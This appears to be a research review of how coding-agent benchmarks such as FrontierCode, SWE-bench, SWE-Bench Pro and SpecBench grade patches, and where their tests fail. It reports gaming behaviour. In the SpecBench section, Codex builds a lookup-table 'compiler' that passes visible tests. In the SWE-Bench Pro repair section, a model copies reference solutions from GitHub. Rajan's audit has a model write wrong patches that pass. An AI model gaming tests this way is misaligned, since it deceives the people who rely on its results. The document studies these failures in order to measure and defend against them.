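Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow, and the 68% baseline shows how much their decisions vary. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their requirements once for each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presented the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to build.

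The grading program combines several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The program's behaviour | It runs hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the patch. |
| Damage to existing code, build and style | It runs commands such as the project's own checks. |
| The agent's tests | It runs them on the original code, where they have to fail. |
| The scope of the change | It limits which files and how many lines the patch may change. |
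| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written requirement. |

Running the agent's tests on the original code applies the fail-to-pass criterion to tests the agent wrote itself. But this doesn't show that a test expects the right result, because a test with a wrong expected value can also fail on the original code.

Adapting the hidden tests is meant to prevent false negatives. If a correct patch uses a different function name or error message, the language model edits the tests, or sometimes the program, until they match. This would help with tasks such as scikit-learn-14520, where the tests check for wording that the agent can't know. But the model could also remove a legitimate requirement that the patch violates. To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong solution, then checks that a valid alternative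 passes.

Maintainers mark each requirement as blocking or non-blocking. A patch that violates any blocking requirement scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the requirements that it meets. Blocking requirements can concern the form of the code as well as its behaviour, as in a task from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it for every warning in the program. For messages of several lines, the maintainer wants all the lines to go through the function. Shortened, the two versions look like this:

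```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place, so no test of the current output can distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send only the first line to that file. The patch is correct, but it scores zero on FrontierCode because the maintainer would not merge it.

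Lu and colleagues, who made FrontierCode, report that it reduces misclassification by 81%. They describe this in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications, including false negatives, compared with other leading benchmarks. The figure is relative, so an 81% reduction from a 30% error rate would leave a rate of about 6%. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

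### Version 2.0 and recent scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking requirements and takes its tasks from 55% more repositories. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning correct behaviour that an agent should infer from the code even if the assignment doesn't mention it. For example, the assignment may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A patch that repairs only the first part completes the assignment as written but leaves the program faulty.

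In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. The audits behind these solutions often found overlooked cases in the merged code, including one security vulnerability that Cognition reported to the project. The reference fixes in benchmarks such as SWE-bench can contain similar mistakes.

All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower than they did on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. The difference between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 to 28 percentage points. The reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average, so the lower scores reflect harder tasks as well as stricter grading.

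In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, according to the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the models were not tested under equal conditions.

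Fable's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, explains that Cognition averages the score over five runs and reports the pass rate separately. If half of a model's patches clear every blocking requirement and meet 90% of the weighted criteria, the model scores 45%. The pass rate therefore can't be lower than the score, so Fable must have cleared all the blocking requirements in at least 49.1% of its runs.

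### SWE-Gate: review comments as tests

FrontierCode uses a language model for some of its judgments. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only requirements that an ordinary test can check, taken from reviewers' comments on real pull requests. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, added a feature by changing a public format that other programs relied on. The feature worked, but a reviewer pointed out that the change would break those programs and suggested adding a new parameter instead.

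A language model extracted such requests from the comments, and a rule-based filter removed those that concerned only formatting, naming or documentation. An agent then planted a bug in a suitable place in another project and built a repair task in which the same kind of requirement applied. Each task has a functional test for the bug, another test for the reviewer's requirement, and two sample patches. Both patches fix the bug, but only one meets the requirement, which shows that the tests measure different things and that a patch can pass both.

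In one of the 303 tasks, a function that exports tables to a statistics program silently accepts a type of data it can't handle. The functional test checks that the function now raises an error. The reviewer required the error message to name the unsupported type, so the second test exports complex numbers and checks that the message contains `complex128`.

He and colleagues gave these tasks to four models, once with the reviewer's requirement in the instructions and once without it. When the agents knew the requirement, 644 patches passed the functional tests and 221 of those (34.3%) failed the reviewer's test. The total in the last column follows from the published rates:

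| Model | Patches that pass the functional tests | Share of these that fail the reviewer's test | The same share when the agent doesn't know the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 34.3% | about 49% |

Stating the requirement helped, but fewer patches passed the functional tests when the agents also had to meet it, 644 instead of about 706. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may steer an agent away from a simple repair that works. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

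The 34.3% figure doesn't estimate how often reviewers would object to ordinary patches, because He et al. kept a task only if a natural repair could violate its requirement. The bugs are also artificial, and the requirements come from other projects.

The two conditions also show that whether a patch is wrong or merely unwelcome depends on the assignment. A patch that raises an error without naming the data type fully resolves the issue as written, and a reviewer who wants the name is asking for an improvement. Once the instructions require the name, the same patch does not follow them. He and colleagues had discarded the comments about style, so the 221 failures concern testable properties such as error messages, data formats and compatibility. Adding tests to a benchmark can catch such failures, but METR's maintainers also rejected patches for verbose code and poor style, which tests of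 behaviour cannot detect.

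## Audits of benchmark tests

Audits start from the task, whereas re-testing and maintainer review start from particular patches. Reviewers compare the text the agent receives with the tests that grade its patch, and judge whether a correct patch could fail or a wrong one could pass. Several groups audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. Most of the faults they found were tests that reject correct work, but these are also easier to notice than tests that accept wrong work.

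### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six percentage points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

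They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which makes 82. The published percentages give these counts:

- **Narrow tests (49 tasks)** insist on an implementation detail that the task text does not mention.
- **Wide tests (26 tasks)** check additional behaviour that the task text does not ask for.
- **Other faults (7 tasks)** fit neither description.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wants pyreverse to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram as a string. One of the test files contains this line:

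```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The developers added `get_annotation` in their own fix, and the name does not appear in the issue text. If an agent's patch has no function with that name in the same place, Python stops at this line and runs none of the tests in the file, so the patch fails even if every diagram is right. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but their filter missed this one.

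The tests for the task sympy-18199 are wide because they cover three issues, while the task text contains only one. That issue concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 are both divisible by 17. The pull request behind the task closed two other issues as well, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not prime. OpenAI's models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

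Unfair tests lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A pass on such a task is partly a sign that the model saw the project's later history in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

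### How much of the benchmark is affected

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. As a share of the whole benchmark, the figure is much lower:

```text
138 × 59.4% ≈ 82 faulty tasks
82 / 500    ≈ 16%
```

This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks accept o3's solutions but could still reject correct solutions that differ from them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise argues that the sample shows how tests go wrong, but that only a representative sample could show how often.

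Two groups have since examined all 500 tasks. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared each issue with its pull request and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). Mismatches were most common among the hardest tasks, affecting 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved and 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. OpenAI's sample consists of hard tasks, so it should have a higher proportion of faulty tasks than the full set.

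The 13.6% is close to OpenAI's 16%, but the two figures measure different things. Wang, Xu and He counted 22 tasks in which the pull request included changes beyond those described in the issue, similar to OpenAI's 26 tasks with wide tests. But they found only one task whose test requires exact wording that isn't in the issue, while OpenAI counted 49 with narrow tests. Their largest group, 30 tasks, has a faulty reference fix, because the developers later had to repair a bug it introduced or complete the fix. Those 30 tasks are a problem for all the studies that re-tested patches, because those studies used the reference fix to decide what was correct.

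In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found overly strict tests in 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). They had two language models read each task's text and fail-to-pass tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted only if both models answered no. In django-16667, for example, a form for entering dates crashes on very large numbers. The task is to stop the crash, but the test also requires the form to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the date as the user typed it fails, even though Django's form already handles other invalid dates that way.

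Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that people had already classified. It flagged 100 of 112 tasks with known strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 that seemed fair. These were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones. The 23% also includes tests that reject a reasonable fix that agents rarely write, and these may have little effect on scores.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the review by four maintainers, found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. This could still be consistent with 16% of tasks being faulty. An unfair test leads to a wrong rejection only if an agent writes a correct patch that fails it. METR also counted a rejection as wrong only if a maintainer would have merged the patch, and the maintainers accepted just 39% of the AI patches that had passed. If 16% of the 27 issues (about four) had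 faulty tests, and the maintainers had accepted failing patches for those issues at the same 39% rate, they would have found one or two wrong rejections. The sample is also small enough to allow a true rate of up to about 19%.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit had three parts:

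1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and picked out 286 tasks that might be broken.
2. Investigator agents examined these tasks in the project's own environment, where they could run tests and look for conventions in nearby code. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
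3. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They formed an opinion from the task text, the tests and the reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types. Overly strict tests enforce details that the task text doesn't specify. Underspecified task texts omit requirements that the tests enforce but an agent couldn't reasonably infer. These two types were previously called narrow and wide tests. Misleading task texts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. All three types can make a correct patch fail. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, lets an incomplete patch pass.

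The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage. It was the engineers' most common label for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agents identified it in 30 (4.1%). One possible reason is that an overly strict test fails a sensible patch, which gives an investigator a failure to explain, whereas a test that misses something lets the attempts pass. The initial filter may have missed low-coverage tasks for the same reason, and the engineers saw only tasks it selected.

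In re-tests, Yu and colleagues rejected accepted patches on 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (65%), a much higher share than 9.4%. Reviewers who read a test notice large omissions, such as a requested feature that no test touches, but finding the one unusual input that a patch handles badly usually takes a deliberate search.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026 Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published a repaired version of the benchmark. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which leaves 642. Each of the 480 tasks they changed or removed appears once here, under its main defect:

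| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something that the task text never states | 119 | 22 |
| The task text contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The task text gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or its environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
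| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had unfair tests. About half of the changes concern the grading program, which on many tasks ran a project's whole test suite when it needed to run only a few files. The tests required something unstated in 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

Dan and colleagues used two audits to find suspicious tasks. In the first, a model compared the task text with the tests and the reference fix, and a human auditor reviewed what it found. In the second, coding agents attempted every task and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. The second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some defects show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours examining every flag,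 about two hours per task, and dismissed the flags on 45 tasks.

The engineers required the task text to state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, without explaining how the fix achieves it. In one task, an agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, agents reported the name of its folder, `Sample.app`, as the task text seemed to require. The test expects `Sample`. The engineers kept the test unchanged and added to the text that the program should remove the extension. No agent had solved the original version, and all five systems tested solved the revised one.

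A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then checked each revised text by writing a solution from it alone. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is good evidence that a competent reader can now pass the tests, but it cannot detect weak tests, because a correct solution passes those too.

The rule also explains why 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests were discarded. The one exception needed only a single extra check. Adding a sentence to the task text can make a strict test fair, but it can't replace a missing test. In one discarded task, the tests for a new cache (a store of recent results) covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. Fixing this would have required new tests, which the engineers did not write. New tests would have needed their own audit,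 since they could be too strict or wrong.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks, all but four, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested passed 87.2%. Some of the increase in scores since July comes from newer models, but the repairs clearly contributed. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with revised texts, 18 of which every agent had failed before. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

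The agents were also cut off from the internet after one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The grading program now applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project, so an agent's other changes to its machine can't affect the result.

Most of these repairs help correct patches pass. Removing 33 tasks with weak tests is the main step to keep wrong patches from passing, and it depends on reviewers having recognised that those tests were weak.

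### Asking a model for wrong patches that pass

A more direct way to find weak tests is to have a model try to write patches that pass them without solving the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue text, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write up to three such patches per task.

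Patches passed the tests on 14 tasks. On three of these, every passing patch was the same as the reference fix, apart from trivial differences in wording. For the other 11, another model wrote a script that runs the patch and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results. On all 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. The first version of the paper lacked this check and reported 28.6%.

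Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the lines from the reference fix and three times without them. The averages were:

| Attacking model | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input that the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

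The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs from the reference fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative. The rates in both columns depend on the attacker as much as on the tests, and a better model will probably find more gaps. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

Rajan then tested whether incorrect patches could pass the tests for 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, after the benchmark had been repaired. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once with the hidden tests in view and once without. An attempt counted as a success only if its patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an additional test that the reference fix passed. This happened on 23 of the 100 tasks. On another 35, a patch passed the benchmark's tests, but Rajan could not determine whether it was wrong. Dan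 and colleagues had found insufficient tests in under 5% of the original tasks and discarded nearly all of those tasks.

These attacks show what the tests allow when a model looks for gaps. Agents trying to solve the task should submit far fewer wrong patches, and Rajan also checked this on DeepSWE. Of 1,344 accepted patches by five leading models, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement in the task text. Two models screened these differences and both classified the same 47 patches as wrong. A stricter review by a model confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the accepted patches.

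Yao and colleagues had found that 43.5% of accepted patches on the same benchmark were wrong. The two groups used different patches, so their figures are not directly comparable. But Rajan's 40% is close to 43.5%, which suggests that the groups may disagree more about which differences in behavior matter than about how the patches behave. Rajan treats the 0.9% as a lower limit.

### Wrong fixes in released training data

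Developers also use tests to select training examples. SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by planting bugs in Python projects, comes with 5,016 attempts that its creators used to train a coding model. They kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. The training data for another model, from a collection called R2E-Gym, consists of similar attempts at tasks from real projects. Rajan compared samples of the patches in both sets with the reference fixes, leaving out patches that matched them:

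| Training set | Patches compared | Differ on an input that the issue describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |

Language models made all the judgments in the last column. The first model marked 60 SWE-smith patches as wrong. A second model, which wasn't shown those verdicts, marked 56 of the same patches and another 32 as wrong. The share of wrong patches in SWE-smith is 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as the order or format of the output. In 15 cases the patch followed the issue text more closely than the reference fix did. In a third set, released by Nvidia in October 2026, Rajan found that 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong.

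### Tests written to repair tests

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to catch the wrong patches. A useful test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. Rajan examined six of these failures, and each came from a mistake in the test, such as a wrong import or an expected value that contradicted the function's documentation.

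Running each new test on the reference fix catches these mistakes with little effort. A test that passes on both the reference fix and the wrong patch is harder to spot by reading. Rajan asked a model to judge whether each test would catch its target, then ran the tests to check. Among the tests that the model approved and for which execution gave a clear answer, 31 of 61 caught their target. In one run, the model classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The experiment was small and used an old model. Rajan later used newer models, executed every test, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

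A test can meet both conditions and still be too strict, like some of the tests Yu and colleagues corrected. Running it on the reference fix and one wrong patch cannot reveal this fault, which appears only when the test rejects a correct solution that differs from the reference fix.

### Stricter tests and looser tests

When a task description doesn't specify a behavior, the test writer has to decide whether to check it. A strict test rejects correct patches that made a different choice, while a loose one accepts patches that handle the behavior incorrectly. Aggarwal and Hu measured this by loosening tests and regrading old patches. The patches came from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and each had failed the fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests, and each edited test still had to fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix.

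On tasks with tests that both models had flagged as too strict, 61% of 2,186 failed patches now passed. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches passed the loosened tests. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks. On four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected were wrong, because they fixed the case in the issue but missed a related case that the original test had covered.

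Some of the 61% are probably wrong too. One loosened test, for a task about file paths, accepts any absolute path that contains the word "pylint", including paths that the issue gives no reason to accept. Each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks if all the newly accepted patches were correct, but the true gain is smaller.

The better choice depends on the purpose of the tests. Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches, half of them correct, and compare two invented test suites:

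| | Strict suite | Loose suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that fail | 20% | 2% |
| Wrong patches that pass | 5% | 20% |
| Patches that pass | 425 | 590 |
| Share of passing patches that are correct | 94% | 83% |

The agents' measured success rate is 42.5% with the strict suite and 59% with the loose one, while their true rate is 50%. The strict suite is the better choice for someone who wants to merge a patch because it passed, even though it rejects 100 correct patches.

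Dan and colleagues avoided part of this trade-off by changing the task text to state requirements, so that tests could enforce them without rejecting correct work. But an agent that reads a requirement no longer has to infer it from the surrounding code, which makes the task easier and less like an ordinary bug report. The method also fails when a test depends on how the developers happened to write their fix. Dan and colleagues discarded those tasks because stating the requirement would give away the solution.

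## Large programs built against a test suite

Most of the patches examined so far change a small part of a working program. Agents also write whole programs from a description and a set of tests, and the result can run to tens of thousands of lines. Hardly anyone reads that much code, so a passing test suite is often the only evidence that the program is finished.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable that evidence is. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can see and run one suite while it works. Each of these visible tests checks a single feature, while the hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification requires. The reference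 version passes both suites.

One task is to write a database. Separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might need all three in one query, such as this one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
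HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

The main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

```text
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. All the models averaged close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, a gap that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version. The largest gap on programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On programs over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

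Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared is 0.21), and part of the trend may come from thinner testing. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten tests per thousand lines. Those over 25,000 lines average 54 visible tests for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The experiment can't separate the effect of program length from that of sparser testing.

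### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the goal behind it. Some runs clearly fit this description. In one, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

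Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded this compiler because it kept only the version that scored highest on the visible tests. Selecting programs by their test results can therefore favour a fake even when a real one is available.

But such exploits were rare. More often, programs failed because their features worked separately but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking.

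Ordinary mistakes can produce this gap even if the author never tried to game the tests. Suppose every feature of a database works alone and any two features work together 95% of the time. A query that combines four features contains six pairs, so it works about 74% of the time if the pairs fail independently. If the visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests combine four, the database would score 100% on the visible tests and about 74% on the hidden ones. The author can also fix any faults the visible tests expose, which raises the visible score but leaves the faults that only the hidden tests would catch.

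Two other results point towards unfinished work. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if the difficulty lay in making the parts fit together. Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. If agents were neglecting combinations only because nothing rewarded them, this should have helped everywhere. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points and several others barely moved. (The database has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth nine points.)

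Without a comparison to human programmers given the same specification and visible tests, we can't tell how much of the gap is normal for a first version. The agent's motive makes little difference to someone deciding whether to use the program, since the visible score is too high either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because an agent that builds lookup tables needs tests it can't see, while one that can't combine features needs to get better at programming.

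### Claude's C compiler

C compilers have unusually good tests. Over decades, compiler developers have collected suites of small programs with known results. These work much like conformance suites, which are sets of tests that every implementation of a standard should pass. The GCC torture suite alone has more than 900 programs.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project at Anthropic that used these suites. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks and wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and Carlini did not supervise the individual steps. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because an agent with a flawed test suite "will solve the wrong problem."

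The compiler passed 99% of most of the suites, including the torture suite. The agents then moved on to real software, and there the independent tests ran out. The Linux kernel either starts or it doesn't, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
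2. If the kernel works, the fault lies outside that selection.
3. If it fails, the script hands some of the selected files back to GCC and tries again, which narrows down the faulty files.

Different agents could now work on different files. Some pairs of files failed together but worked separately, and these needed a further search.

The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It still had several faults:

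- It cannot build every project that GCC can.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that runs, were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode with a 32-kilobyte limit on code. Claude's version of this code exceeded 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.
- Its output runs more slowly than GCC's does with all optimisation switched off.

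New features also kept breaking old ones, even after Carlini added stricter checks on every change. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026). In his review, published by Modular, he also identified design choices that suggest the code was optimised for the tests, and he predicted that the compiler would not generalise well to programs outside them.

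Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on the SpecBench tests, which the agents had never seen. By then it had grown to 186,000 lines:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table | 97% | 0% |
| Codex's earlier compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Claude's compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A working compiler and a table of stored answers score almost the same on the visible tests. Claude's compiler also has a gap of 14.5 points, though nobody built it to pass these visible tests. So a gap alone does not show that an agent gamed the suite.

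Nearly all of its hidden failures have one cause. The compiler accepts invalid programs that it should reject, such as those that pass too many values to a function. Here a function that takes two numbers gets three:

```c
int area(int width, int height) { return width * height; }
int main(void) { return area(4, 5, 6); }
```

The torture suite tests whether valid programs produce the right output but not whether invalid ones produce an error, so the agents had little reason to make the compiler detect invalid programs. The 83.3% pass rate also overstates how well the compiler does outside that suite, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from it. If the compiler passes all 150, it passes about two thirds of the other 149.

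Carlini's case report shows that agents can write a compiler able to build Linux, and that a program can pass 99% of its tests while lacking a whole category of behaviour. It can't show how often either happens, because Carlini chose the project as a stress test in a field with excellent tests and an existing compiler to compare against, and people seldom write up failed projects. SpecBench, by contrast, has a fixed set of tasks and repeated runs, and re-tests of accepted patches likewise found higher error rates on long tasks.

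### Faults that strong test suites missed

Compilers written by people also contain faults that their own tests don't catch. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) cites the best-known evidence, the 2011 paper on Csmith by Yang, Chen and colleagues. Csmith writes random but valid C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

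"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. This testing led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested, including GCC and LLVM, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to these suites barely raised their coverage, so the existing tests had probably run much of the faulty code without exposing the faults.

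SQLite, a widely used database library, may be the most thoroughly tested program of its kind. According to its documentation, SQLite had about 156,000 lines of code in 2023 and 92 million lines of tests, 590 times as many. The tests simulate power cuts, full disks and memory shortages. One suite runs 7.2 million queries on SQLite and four other databases and compares the answers. A script also alters the program's branches to check whether the tests detect the changes, a method called mutation testing.

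SQLite reached 100% modified condition/decision coverage, the standard for critical aircraft software, in July 2009. Five years later, a new kind of fuzzer (a program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs) began to find many problems in it. Most were failed assertions (internal checks that stop the program when they fail), but some were crashes and a few were wrong results. The researcher Manuel Rigger later found many more queries that returned wrong answers, mostly in obscure cases.

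SQLite's developers think that full test coverage may have contributed to the bugs that outside fuzzers found. A line that guards against a supposedly impossible situation contains a branch that no test can reach, so a coverage target discourages programmers from writing it. Without that line, malformed input does more damage. SQLite now avoids this problem by marking such lines for special treatment, and its own fuzzer tries hundreds of millions of cases a day. Reports from outside fuzzers have nearly stopped. The developers still work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand before each release, and sometimes find a problem in a test run that passed. They consider this much testing worthwhile for SQLite but probably not for a typical application.

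### What a machine-checked proof covers

A test runs a program on one input, while a proof based on the program's instructions can cover every input. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs, made with the company Theorem, of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the proofs' exact scope.

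Each proof starts from an existing fuzz test, a short program that passes arbitrary data to some function in the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many inputs and looks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome into a general claim that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof of this claim in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

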